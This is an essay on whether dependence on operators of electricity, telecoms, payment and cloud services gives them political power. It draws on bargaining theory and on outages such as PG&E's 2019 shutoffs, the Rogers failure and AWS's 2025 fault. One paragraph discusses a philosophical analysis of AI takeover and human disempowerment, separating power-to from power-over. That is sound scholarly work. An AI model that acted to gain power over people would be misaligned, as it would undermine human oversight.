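# Why dependence on a utility or platform rarely gives its operator political power

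## What dependence on an operator is, and what would count as political power

Almost everyone in a modern society uses electricity, telecommunications, payments and cloud computing, and few people could replace these services for themselves. The operator of such a service is whoever runs it day to day and could stop it, whether or not they own the equipment. Operators could clearly do harm, but they have seldom governed the people who need them. Political scientists and sociologists have long argued over how one party's dependence becomes another party's power. They were mostly writing about states, communities and small groups, but their distinctions also apply to utilities.

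A grid company could cut off a city's electricity, yet it takes orders from a regulator. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, came close to demonstrating this in October 2019, when it cut power on purpose to keep its equipment from starting wildfires. At the peak, nearly 1 million customers in 38 counties had no electricity, some for as long as a week, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *PG&E should be fined $166 million for botched power shut-offs* (2020). The state's regulator penalised PG&E $106 million for violating the guidelines on such shutoffs (California Public Utilities Commission, *CPUC Holds PG&E Accountable for Flawed Implementation of Fall 2019 PSPS Events*, 2021), and the state did not start taking orders from the company. The main violation was that PG&E's website was unavailable, according to CBS News' *PG&E Fined $106 Million For Violating Guidelines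 During Public Safety Power Shutoffs*. In the same month as the penalty, the regulator also sought comment on stricter rules for how utilities must warn customers and reduce the effects of shutoffs, according to a later notice (California Public Utilities Commission, 2021).

PG&E had only $20 million of the penalty left to pay, because the commission subtracted $86 million of bill credits that shareholders had already funded at the governor's direction. The commission's own consumer watchdog had asked for nearly $166 million. PG&E was also trying to prevent fires rather than win a concession from the state, so the episode can't show what would have happened if it had sought one. It does show that a company can control the power supply and still answer to officials for how it uses that control.

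The effects of an operator's failure depend on the service it provides. If a grid company stops supplying electricity, lighting, lifts, refrigeration and much water pumping fail, either at once or as batteries and generators run down. A telecommunications operator carries calls, messages and data, so its failure cuts people off from the emergency services and each other. If a payment operator stops (for example, a card network or the system through which banks settle with one another), shops cannot take cards and wages do not arrive. A cloud provider rents out computing and storage over the internet, so its failure makes its customers' websites, records and internal software unavailable.

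### Reliance, dependence and power

Reliance on a service is the loss a user would suffer if every supplier stopped providing it. Dependence on an operator is the loss that would remain if that one operator stopped providing the service and the user switched to the best alternative. The political scientist David Baldwin illustrates the difference with drugstores in *Interdependence and power* (1980). Someone within walking distance of ten drugstores would hardly feel dependent on any one of them, but someone with only one within fifty miles would. Both people have the same need for medicine, but the second has fewer substitutes, meaning other ways of getting the same result that the operator does not control.

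Baldwin defines dependence as the opportunity cost of ending a relationship, a sense of the word that he traces back through Adam Smith to Machiavelli. Dependence therefore comes in degrees. A minister who says that the country "has no alternative" to a supplier usually means that the alternatives cost more than the country is willing to pay.

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, splits the same quantity into two parts. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things that A provides, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. He then equates dependence with power:

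P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

An operator's dependence on others matters as much as their dependence on it. An operator that needs its customers' money or a state's permission to dig up roads gives those customers or that state power over it. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power over each other a power advantage.

Taken at face value, Emerson's equations give the operator political power by definition, but he means potential power, the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He expects it to show only when A demands something that B does not want to give. He also does not limit it to one kind of demand, since a person who depends on someone for love and respect may follow them into crime. Baldwin takes nearly the opposite view on this last point, and I would find it hard to name a disagreement that matters more for utilities.

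In his view, a claim about power means almost nothing unless it specifies who has power over whom and in what matters. The United States may depend on Saudi Arabia for oil but not in arms-control talks. A firm can use money to convert one economic resource into another, but politics has no equivalent currency, so power over one matter is hard to convert into power over another.

People use the word "power" for three different things. Market power is the ability to impose higher prices or worse terms than competition would allow. A card network has it if it can raise the fee on every purchase because shops have no alternative. Influence is the ability to shape government decisions through persuasion, money or expertise, without any threat to stop the service, as when a telephone company's engineers talk legislators out of a technical rule. Political power is the ability to make a government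 act against its will on matters beyond the terms of the service. A grid company would have it if it could get a criminal prosecution dropped by threatening a blackout. A threat to cut, slow or deny a service unless someone meets a demand is called a withdrawal threat.

Many scholars define power more widely. Robert Dahl defined it as A getting B to do something that B would not otherwise have done. Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange* shows that, under this definition, customers exercise power over a shopkeeper whether they pay the marked price for a loaf of bread or pull a gun. Every utility that sends out a bill would then be powerful, which leaves little to investigate. The narrower usage follows Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), which distinguishes power from influence by the threat of sanctions.

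Baldwin dislikes the phrase "against its will" because a threat works by changing the consequences of each option, and people cannot say whether they are willing to do something until they know the consequences. Few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but most would for a million. So the phrase should mean only that the government would have chosen differently if nobody had threatened it.

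### The inference from dependence to power

In full, the argument that operators must hold political power runs like this:

1. Society needs the service.
2. One operator can stop it.
3. Stopping it would hurt the government more than obeying would.
4. The operator would really do it.
5. Nobody could take the service over in time.
6. Therefore the operator can dictate to the government.

Being able to switch off a service that people depend on does not necessarily give a company political power. PG&E was in that position across a large part of California in 2019 and ended up paying a penalty. Yet people often assume that if a country cannot manage without a company's servers, and the company could switch them off, the company has power over the country.

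Bachrach and Baratz show what is missing with a story about a sentry who confronts three men with the same gun and never exercises power with it. He levels the gun at each man and orders him to halt. The first man halts, but only because he is a soldier trained to obey sentries, and he would have halted if the sentry had been unarmed. The second, a saboteur, charges the gate and dies, so the sentry has used force without obtaining obedience. The third wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. Bachrach and Baratz think the victim exercised power in this case.

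For a threat to confer power, they argue, the threatened party must know what the other side wants and must regard the sanction as a loss. It must also care more about what it would lose by refusing than about what it would give up by complying, and it must believe that the threat is not idle. Those last requirements are close to the premises about harm and about the operator's resolve, and they concern the government's priorities and beliefs, which no amount of control over cables and transformers can guarantee. (Bargaining theory has more to say about when such threats succeed.)

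The premise about takeover comes from Emerson's point about availability. It is a separate premise because a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can sometimes create an alternative after the operator makes a threat, by sending in its own staff or a rival's. Takeover time is how long the state or a rival needs to restore adequate service without the operator's cooperation. A threat to shut down a network gives the operator much less leverage if outside engineers could restart it by morning than if nobody could replace the operator within a year.

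Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Whether stopping the service would hurt the government more than obeying depends on the demand. A government might grant a building permit to avoid a week of blackouts, but endure a month of them rather than cancel an election. The premises support the claim that the operator can get its way when obeying would hurt the government less than the outage would, but "dictate" suggests much more than that.

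Dependence can still be turned into political power. Baldwin gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which might use its ability to cut Japan's oil supply to change Japan's position on the Arab-Israeli dispute. The same threat from Egypt would achieve little, because Japan did not depend on Egyptian oil. But Japan could not fine Saudi Arabia or rewrite the rules for its wells, because Saudi Arabia is a sovereign state, whereas a domestic utility operates under the laws of the government it would be threatening.

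In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) finds a similar gap in a simple argument that if AI systems gain power, humans must lose it. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power over someone disempowers that person, but one person's gain in power-to need not disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains a great deal of power-to and may leave everyone else with more as well. Since the case for expecting AI systems to gain power concerns power-to, the simple argument is invalid as it stands. Bales then looks for empirical claims that would repair it. The inference from dependence on an operator to political power has the same gap, because the capacity to switch off a city is a power-to and ruling the city is a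 power-over. It calls for the same treatment, since the missing premise may still be true.

### What would count as a counterexample

Bachrach and Baratz define a power relationship as one in which two parties are in conflict and one complies with the other's wishes because it fears losing something it values more than what it would have gained by refusing. Their definition gives a workable test if we add that the demand must reach beyond the service. A case counts against the pattern if a government opposed a demand that lay outside the terms of the service but granted it because it feared that the operator would stop providing the service.

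A tariff increase that a utility wins by threatening to stop supply fails the test, because the dispute is about the price of the service itself. A tax break also fails if the utility wins it by lobbying rather than by such a threat. An outage that causes great suffering but yields no concession is harm, or what Bachrach and Baratz call force, and is not evidence of power. If the government already wanted the policy, the threat did not change its decision, just as a sentry's threat makes no difference to a soldier who would halt for any sentry.

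Some cases are borderline. A platform that threatens to leave a country unless parliament drops a law on how platforms treat their users is still bargaining entirely or mostly over its own terms, but a demand for a new foreign minister would clearly go beyond them. Successes also vary in size. Bachrach and Baratz ask over what range of matters a party has power, how strongly, and over how many people. A single concession that the government reverses a month later should count for less than a standing veto over policy.

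### Why "rarely" is hard to measure

"Rarely" is a claim about frequency, and no complete count exists of the threats operators have made, let alone of the occasions on which they could have made one. The second gap may be worse. Baldwin points out that an actor may be able to influence another but not want to. A water or power company that only ever wanted a better tariff from its government will look powerless, though nobody found out what else it could have obtained.

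Secrecy distorts the record further. A government that has given in to a threat has good reason to hide it, and the operator may prefer silence too, while a failed threat is more likely to lead to a court case or a seizure, which leaves records. There may also have been no threat. In Baldwin's example, Japan might adjust its policy without a word from Saudi Arabia, simply because it guessed what the Saudis wanted. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, and it can also make an actor look more powerful than it is. Bachrach and Baratz observe that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will see them all enacted, but has no power over Congress on that account. An operator that asks only for what ministers would have granted anyway could look powerful in the same way. Historians can check for that error by asking whether the ministers objected,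 but they may find no evidence of silent compliance.

Both problems arise because a claim that a threat changed a government's decision is also a claim about what the government would have decided without the threat, which nobody observes.

The best-known cases also come from strong states, which have their own courts, police, money and engineers. PG&E, for example, faced the government of California. The pattern would be most likely to fail in a poor country that depends on one foreign-run power station, or on a single payment system its officials do not understand, so the claim that dependence rarely gives an operator political power is much less certain there. Famous cases alone are therefore not enough to support the claim. Better evidence would be an explanation of why governments can usually endure the outage, doubt the threat or take over the service in time, if that explanation also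 applied to unrecorded cases.

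## When a threat to withdraw a service works

A threat to withdraw a service works when the government would rather give in than endure an outage, and believes the operator will carry out the threat. Scholars disagree about how often dependence puts a government in that position. If power equals dependence, as Emerson held, a company that is a city's only source of electricity should have great power over that city. But Emerson expected such a relationship to be unstable, and later work on bargaining questioned whether dependence leads to political concessions at all.

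### How the weaker side restores the balance

An imbalance tempts the stronger side to use its power, and the weaker side then has a reason to change its position. Emerson argues that his equations allow exactly four remedies, because the weaker side's dependence can fall in two ways and the stronger side's can rise in two ways. A city that depends on one operator could try any of them:

1. **Want the service less.** If the city insulates its buildings and its factories use less power, a blackout costs it less.
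2. **Find other sources.** The city could connect to a neighbouring grid or keep its records with a second cloud provider. Emerson's own example is a group of home builders with only one lender, who will welcome any new lender that appears.
3. **Give the operator more to lose.** Emerson calls this giving status, by which he means anything from prestige to money. A long franchise with a guaranteed return would do it.
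4. **Take away the operator's alternatives.** If every town in the region bargains as one, the operator cannot drop a single town and live off the others. Emerson compares this to workers forming a union.

Coalitions also help explain why a demand about something other than the service is harder to win than a demand about the service. Emerson imagines a dean who makes a professor hand in grades on time. The rest of the faculty support the dean, so the professor complies. If the dean used the same sanctions to make the professor polish his car, the faculty would side with the professor. A power company that disconnects people for unpaid bills is like the dean asking for grades, since customers who pay their own bills have little reason to object. If the company threatened a blackout to get a minister sacked, those customers would have reason to oppose it, as the faculty would oppose the dean's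 demand about his car.

Emerson built the theory mainly on research into small groups. He reports two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. These results fit his account of dependence, but the situation they come from is very different from that of a government facing a utility.

The weaker side can also change its values so that obeying is less painful, which Emerson calls cost reduction. For instance, a ministry might come to see an operator's demands as sensible industrial policy. It would still depend on the operator as much as before, and Emerson notes that someone who adapts this way remains vulnerable to new demands.

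Most of these remedies are slow. A city can't build a connection to another grid during a blackout, so balancing better explains why an operator's leverage tends to decline over the years than why a threat would fail in the short term.

### The cost of breaking the relationship

Baldwin measures dependence by the opportunity cost of ending the relationship, a single quantity that covers both of Emerson's factors. He remarks that someone who cornered the market in brussels sprouts would gain little power, because people lose little by going without them, however few sellers there are. A government can compare the opportunity cost of losing a service with what it would lose by making a concession.

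Baldwin also separates dependence from sensitivity, which is how strongly a change on one side affects the other. American caviar prices may closely follow foreign ones, yet nobody calls the United States dependent on caviar. Sensitivity can even rise as dependence falls, because buyers react most strongly to a small price change when they can easily switch. If a cloud provider loses half its customers after a slight price rise, the customers who left were very sensitive to its prices but hardly dependent on it.

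The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Baldwin cites, doubted that the less dependent country must prevail. The more dependent country may care more about the outcome, and its determination may make up for its weaker position.

### Wagner's objection

Wagner (1988) goes further in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, arguing that being less dependent does not by itself give a side political influence. An invented example shows the steps of the argument.

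Suppose a power company and a city are negotiating a one-year contract. The company is in a strong position and can get a price $60 million above the lowest it would accept. It would also like the city to dismiss an official. The dismissal is worth $5 million to the company and would cost the city the equivalent of $20 million.

The company can't add the dismissal to the contract for nothing, because it has already used its strong position to raise the price. To get the dismissal as well, it would have to cut the price by at least $20 million, and the dismissal is worth only $5 million to it. It will therefore take the higher price and leave the official alone. If the dismissal were worth $30 million to the company, the two sides would make a deal, because any discount between $20 million and $30 million would leave both better off.

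If the city were twice as dependent, the company could get $120 million instead of $60 million, but the dismissal would still cost the city $20 million and be worth only $5 million to the company. The city's dependence therefore affects how much the company gets overall, but whether any of it comes as a political concession depends on how much each side values that concession. The weaker side could buy political favours in the same way. The city might pay a higher price in return for the company's support in a referendum if it valued that support more than the company minded giving it.

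The only assumption about bargaining that Wagner needs for this result is that the two sides do not settle on one deal when another would be better for both. He considers only two parties, but thinks adding more would, if anything, make asymmetry matter less.

Wagner's main target was Hirschman, whose 1945 book argued that ordinary trade could give a large country power over a small one. Nazi Germany paid eastern European countries more than world prices for their exports, but Hirschman denied that these subsidies were necessary for its influence. Some readers nevertheless took him to mean that Germany had bought its influence this way, which would fit Wagner's argument. Wagner in fact disagrees with Hirschman, and even concludes that a large state whose tariffs already extract the most it can from trade cannot use that trade for political influence.

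Utilities complicate the argument because the law often caps their prices. A company that cannot charge as much as its market position would allow has some unused bargaining power, which it might use to make political demands. It could instead ask the government to raise the cap, but voters notice their electricity bills, so a minister may prefer to grant a quiet political favour. A price cap could therefore make political demands more attractive than they are in Wagner's model.

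Wagner also grants that a supplier may have more bargaining power than its market position suggests when consumers face interruptions in supply, as with oil, especially if officials ration what remains. A blackout is an extreme case of such an interruption.

His argument gives a reason why an operator in a strong position would often ask for money, but that reason does not apply if the operator cares more about politics than money. The argument does not show that threats to withdraw a service fail.

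### Evidence that lopsided dependence gives leverage

The economists Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, defend a view closer to Hirschman's. They treat one country's power over another as the difference between how much each depends on the other's exports, and they give more weight to goods that are hard to replace. For a country *n* that buys from a country *i*:

Dependence of n on i = the sum, over all kinds of goods, of (1/θ) × (n's imports of that good from i ÷ n's total imports)

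Power of i over n = (dependence of n on i) − (dependence of i on n)

The symbol θ stands for a good's trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch to other countries' versions when prices change. Suppose a good from one supplier makes up 10% of a country's imports. It adds 0.05 to the country's dependence if its elasticity is 2, but only 0.01 if its elasticity is 10. This weighting is why Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors, scores highly for its size.

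The formula comes from a model in which countries place their orders before they know whether a dispute will arise. If one does, the buyer cannot find another supplier in time. The seller threatens to withhold one kind of good, and the buyer may threaten to retaliate. They then settle on a payment that reflects the difference between the harms they could do each other, and neither carries out its threat. A country starts such a negotiation only if it expects to gain more than the negotiation costs.

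Liu and Yang then calculated power for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with a database of 19 million diplomatic and political events, from offers to meet to military threats. When power between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their engagement rose by 38.4% on average in the following year, or by 18.8% at the median. To test whether trade was driving the diplomacy, they predicted each change in power from what the buyer imported before 2000 and what the seller later exported to everyone else. The predicted changes had a similar effect. The link was strongest for goods with few substitutes and goods the US government classes as critical.

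Countries also seem to worry about this kind of dependence. When a close election in one country soured its relations with another, the second country tended to gain power over the first over the following years, mostly by importing less from it. This is Emerson's remedy of finding other sources or doing without.

But more engagement does not show that a government gave in to a threat, because a government that argues with the threat will also hold more meetings. Liu and Yang say that they cannot assess what the engagement achieved, because they do not observe what would have happened without it. Their model also treats a political concession as a transfer from one side to the other, which leaves out Wagner's question of why a country would take the concession when it could have better economic terms.

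The model fits a utility least well in its assumptions about the side making the threat. In the basic version, the seller loses nothing when it stops exporting. Liu and Yang also work out a version in which the seller has already invested in production, but its losses are still small compared with the buyer's. These assumptions are reasonable for a country that stops selling one product to one of its many customers. But a power company that cuts off its home city loses most of its income and still has to pay its staff.

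The working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, is good evidence that unequal dependence affects how states deal with one another, but much weaker evidence that an operator could command the state it works in.

Less dependence is not always safer. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) find that growing American dependence on Chinese products and markets has made disputes with China costlier for the United States. Cutting that dependence could reduce the concessions needed to keep the peace but also make escalation more likely, because both sides would have less to lose.

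### The conditions for a successful threat

Bargaining theory and the examples above suggest three conditions:

- **Harm:** the damage until the state or a rival can take over exceeds the cost of obeying.
- **Resolve:** the operator would carry out the threat despite its own losses.
- **Finality:** obeying would end the threat.

The harm condition follows from a game that *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict* (Crescenzi 2003) uses to study disputes between states. A challenger makes a demand and threatens to end an economic relationship if the target refuses. If the target does refuse, the challenger either backs down or ends the relationship. If the challenger ends it, the target can still give in or let the dispute turn military.

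Complying costs the target V, the value of what the challenger wants. Refusing, if the dispute then runs its full course, costs the target e from the broken relationship and c from the fight. The target may also lose the fight, with probability p, and have to give up V anyway. So it should comply if

e + c + pV > V

For a utility in its home country, the fight would be a takeover of the service. If the state is sure to win, p is zero, and the government should obey only if e + c > V, that is, if the outage and the takeover together would do it more harm than the concession. The damage depends on substitutes as well as on time. Crescenzi points out that President Carter's threat of a grain embargo put little pressure on the Soviet Union because it could buy grain elsewhere.

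Resolve is the operator's willingness to carry out its threat if the government refuses. Baldwin retells a story by the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and one bailing out water. The rower threatens to throw the other man overboard if he doesn't bail harder, and the other man replies that they would then both drown. An operator has the same problem if stopping the service would ruin it.

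Crescenzi concludes that a target that could not bear to end the relationship will give in even if the challenger could not bear it either, because a challenger that gets its way never has to leave. This seems to overstate the challenger's power. If a government knows that a shutdown would bankrupt the operator, it can refuse and wait for the operator to back down. The operator might still shut down the service to avoid a reputation for bluffing, which Crescenzi counts as a disadvantage of backing down, but it would have to care more about its credibility than about staying in business.

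A threat is more likely to work if giving in would settle the matter. As Emerson noted, someone who gives in can face new demands, and a government that expects one every year should weigh the outage against all of them together. Giving in is also pointless if it will not bring the service back. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), China banned Norwegian salmon for nearly a decade as punishment for the award of a Nobel Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Such a ban may discourage other countries from offending China, but its target has little reason to concede anything if no concession will lift it.

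### A worked example

Suppose an operator's withdrawal would cost society $100 million a day, and the state could restore adequate service in 3 days without the operator's help. The operator demands a concession that would cost the state $2 billion, and it stands to lose $10 billion of assets if it stops the service. For simplicity, assume that the takeover costs nothing and that the government counts society's losses as its own.

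| | Takeover in 3 days | Takeover in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Harm until takeover | $0.3 billion | $9 billion |
| Cost of the concession | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Is the harm condition met? | No | Yes |
| Assets the operator could lose | $10 billion | $10 billion |

If a takeover takes 3 days, refusing costs $300 million and obeying costs $2 billion, so the government should refuse even if it is certain that the operator will carry out its threat. The two costs are equal if the takeover takes 20 days.

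The operator has little reason to carry out the threat either. Suppose the concession is worth $2 billion to it, and it keeps its assets if the government gives in after the service stops. It then risks $10 billion in assets to gain $2 billion, which pays only if the chance of the government giving in is above about 83%. If the government would take the assets anyway once the emergency was over, the operator would lose money even if it won the concession, unless the concession was worth more than $10 billion.

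Lengthening the takeover time to 90 days raises the harm to $9 billion, so the harm condition is met with $7 billion to spare. The operator's possible loss is still $10 billion. A longer outage may make the operator more confident that the government will give in, and so more willing to take the risk, but it doesn't protect the operator from a government that gives in first and punishes it afterwards. A government that expects to be able to punish the operator later has good reason to doubt the threat, even though it could not comfortably endure the outage.

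The pressure on the government also falls as the takeover proceeds. On the first day, the government faces $9 billion of losses. After 70 days, only 20 remain, and the losses still to come are no greater than the cost of the concession. If the government has held out that long, it should continue, because conceding would not recover what it has already lost.

A longer takeover time does not make the operator's promises more reliable either. If the government expects four demands of $2 billion each, obeying them all costs $8 billion, which is still less than the outage would cost. If it expects five, the total is $10 billion, and it would do better to refuse the first demand and bear the 90-day outage.

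## Substitutes and backups for electricity, telecommunications, payments and cloud computing

The worked example used invented figures for the daily harm and the takeover time. The real figures depend on how people can cope when an operator stops service. They can switch to another supplier, for example by buying a SIM card from a rival network. They can draw on reserves such as diesel, batteries or cash. Someone else can run the same equipment, for instance if the state sends engineers into the operator's control room. Or people can do without the service, for example by closing the office or leaving a bill unpaid for a week.

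A reserve works at once but runs out. A rival could serve people indefinitely but may not have the capacity for everyone on the first day. Running someone else's equipment takes knowledge that outsiders often lack. Doing without usually gets harder as food spoils and wages go unpaid.

Almost all the evidence comes from accidents, which are only a rough guide to a deliberate cut-off. The people who know the system best try to restore it after an accident, but they may not do so after a deliberate shutdown. But an operator that simply switches off its equipment may leave it in working order, so outsiders who got into the control room might have less to repair.

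### Electricity

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation. In its final report, published by the European association of grid operators ENTSO-E (2026), the expert panel found no single cause. Voltage control was inadequate, and power plants disconnected one after another.

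In much of Europe, households can choose among many electricity retailers, but all of them deliver over the same wires, so changing retailer does not protect a household from a grid outage. Rooftop solar panels do not help much either, because most of them shut down when the grid does unless the owner has also bought a battery and the equipment to run separately from the grid.

The grid operators had backups of their own. They restored supply with the help of hydroelectric plants and links to France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) by ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. Some plants can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Each of these plants supplies a small island of customers, and engineers then join the islands together. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, although some early attempts had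 failed, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

Most users have no reserve that would last even that long. Hospitals are the main exception. Their generators start within seconds and supply operating theatres, intensive care and other essential circuits, though often not the whole building. Once the stored fuel runs out, the generators depend on deliveries. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has long expected them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store four days of fuel and can plan to evacuate instead.

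Economists measure the harm from a blackout by the value of lost load, which is what users would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity or accept as compensation for losing it. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated this value at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour for British households and small firms at peak time on a winter weekday, roughly a hundred times what households then paid for power.

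At that value, the Spanish blackout would have cost more than £430 million an hour at the start, and about £3.5 billion in all if supply had returned steadily over 16 hours. Spain's main employers' federation put the loss at about €1.6 billion. Its estimate covers lost output, some of which firms can make up later, while the value of lost load also includes inconvenience, such as being stuck on a stopped train. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are far above the $100 million a day in the worked example. With losses on this scale, a government facing a demand that would cost it $2 billion would reach the break-even point in about a day instead of twenty.

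### Telecommunications

Competing phone companies usually have their own networks, so customers can often switch if their provider's network fails. The failure of Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, on 8 July 2022 tested how much this helps. Staff upgrading the network deleted a filter, and a flood of routing information crashed the central routers within minutes. Mobile and fixed services shared those routers, so both went down. The outage lasted 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the regulator commissioned.

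Other carriers' networks kept working during the Rogers outage. A customer in a city could borrow a neighbour's phone, find public Wi-Fi or buy a rival's SIM card, but few people could do so in time for an emergency call. A large proportion of Rogers customers could not reach 9-1-1, according to the industry site BTW Media. A phone can in principle place an emergency call through any network within range, but it may not look for another network while it detects its own, and Rogers' towers were still transmitting although the core network behind them was down. Xona Partners recommended testing emergency roaming, the arrangement for using a rival's network, with the towers transmitting and the core down.

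People in remote places may have only one carrier. Satellite services reach them, but the regulator, the CRTC (2025), notes that someone without a subscription cannot get one immediately when the usual network fails.

In telecommunications, reserves matter mostly because networks need electricity. Batteries at a mobile mast often last only a few hours. After Hurricane Katrina, the US communications regulator tried to require 24 hours of backup power at telephone exchanges and eight at mobile sites, but the rule never took effect. In 2020, the year after PG&E's power shutoffs put many masts out of service, California required 72 hours of backup power for mobile networks in areas with a high fire risk.

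After the Rogers outage, Canada's industry minister told competing carriers to agree on how they would help each other, and in September 2022 twelve of them signed a memorandum covering emergency roaming and mutual assistance. The CRTC, the telecommunications regulator, considers the memorandum too narrow because it is voluntary and its notification procedure applies only when a carrier needs such help. Since November 2025 it has therefore required carriers to report any major outage. An outage of ordinary services is major if it lasts at least 30 minutes and users lose 600,000 minutes of service in total, for example if 10,000 people lose service for an hour. The loss of a community's only carrier also counts. Carriers must notify the authorities within two hours and explain the outage within 30 days of restoring service, as Barchart reported.

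These rules give officials information but do not require anyone to build a spare network. In a separate consultation, the CRTC (2025) asked which measures it should make mandatory and how carriers should decide how long backup power must run. The carriers oppose new obligations. The Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2025-226* (2026) argues that the evidence does not show a systemic problem that would require such obligations.

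The outage also suggests how hard it would be to run someone else's network. Rogers' staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not see the error logs. Outsiders without the staff's help would presumably have needed longer.

### Payments

The Rogers outage stopped debit payments across Canada, even in shops that used another carrier, because Interac, which runs the debit network, depended on Rogers. A post on the network engineers' mailing list NANOG (2024) called Interac "single homed", meaning it had only one network supplier. During the outage, customers could use cash or, where the shop's connection still worked, a credit card. Interac said afterwards that it would add a second supplier.

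Cash is the usual backup for electronic payments. The Dutch central bank advises keeping €70 per adult and €30 per child at home, which it considers enough for about three days of essentials. People can withdraw more only while cash machines have power, a connection and banknotes.

People can sometimes do without banks for months if they trust each other. When a strike closed most Irish banks for over six months in 1970, people kept paying with cheques that nobody could clear, and shopkeepers and publicans judged who could be trusted to pay. The economist Antoin Murphy, who studied the episode, thought this worked because shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers, an advantage that an online shop does not have.

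A country that permanently loses its card networks needs another supplier, and Russia already had one when Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations there in March 2022. A card network passes messages between the shop's bank and the customer's bank and calculates what each owes the other. The suspension would once have stopped most card payments in the country, but Russians continued to pay by card in Russian shops, even with Visa or Mastercard-branded cards.

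After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions, and Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks. Within weeks Russia passed a law to create a national card system under its central bank. The law also put pressure on the foreign networks to send payments within Russia through the new system, and they did so in 2015. A company owned by the central bank then launched its own card, Mir, and the government required public employees and pensioners to receive their salaries and benefits on it.

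By 2022, a Russian organisation had been processing domestic payments for about seven years. The banks, shop terminals and plastic cards stayed in place. In effect, the organisation was already running the part of the system that the foreign companies could have switched off. Russia had built the replacement system while Visa and Mastercard were still operating there, so it had time to test it and fix faults before anyone depended on it alone.

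Russia's domestic card network, Mir, replaced only part of what Russians lost when Visa and Mastercard left. Visa and Mastercard cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and several foreign banks later stopped accepting Mir cards for fear of American sanctions. A state can order its own shops and banks to use a domestic network, but it cannot make foreign ones accept it. The episode is also weak evidence about threats to cut off service, because the companies left after Russia invaded Ukraine and were not offering to stay in return for a concession.

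European officials worry about the same dependence, since Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments in the euro area and many of its countries have no card network of their own. European alternatives are still incomplete in 2026. In 2024 a group of banks launched Wero, which moves money directly from one bank account to another. It began with payments between individuals in Germany, France and Belgium and has since started to reach online shops. In February 2026 its owner agreed with payment schemes in southern Europe and the Nordic countries to connect their services, which would be quicker than persuading everyone to join a new scheme.

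The European Central Bank said in October 2025 that it could pilot a digital euro, an electronic form of cash, in 2027 and be ready to issue it in 2029 if legislators passed the necessary law in 2026. The bank wants people to be able to make small payments between devices without an internet connection. That would help in a telecommunications failure as well as in a dispute with a card company, as long as the devices had battery power.

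### Cloud computing

Cloud computing customers can easily mistake a backup for a substitute. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the two largest cloud providers, had a fault at its data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but knock-on failures extended the disruption to about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

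Servers that were already running kept running, but customers could not start new ones for much of that time. A company that had planned to launch replacements in Virginia therefore could not rely on that plan. Customers who kept copies of their database in other AWS regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Even outside Virginia, some customers could not sign in to manage their systems, and for nearly three hours customers could not open a support request.

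A copy in another AWS region is a good backup against a fault in Virginia, but it wouldn't help if AWS decided to stop serving the customer, because AWS runs both regions. To keep operating then, the customer would need a copy on its own machines or with another provider, and that copy would have to include working software as well as data. A hospital, for example, can't do much with its patient records without a program that can read them.

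Less than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year, according to the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the CMA, the British competition authority. Using several providers at once is more common, especially among large customers, but even they generally spend most of their money with one. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had found earlier in its *Cloud services market study final report* that providers compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time.

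Satisfied customers have no reason to leave, so a low switching rate does not by itself show that customers are unable to. But the CMA also looked at what leaving would involve and found that providers charged fees for moving data out. Their services also differ in features and interfaces, so customers have to rework their software, and staff who know one provider's system may not know another's. These difficulties are what Baldwin means by dependence, and for a large organisation the work can easily take months.

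A rival might not have enough capacity for all the customers who needed to switch either. AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google, in third place, had 5–10%. If AWS or Microsoft stopped, the other providers would need to absorb about a third of the market, and the data centres they would need for that are slow and expensive to build.

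Outsiders, such as a government's engineers, could not easily run the equipment either, because they would be starting with software they had never seen. During the Virginia outage, the system that manages AWS's servers became too overloaded to make progress. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and its own engineers needed about three hours to get the system working again.

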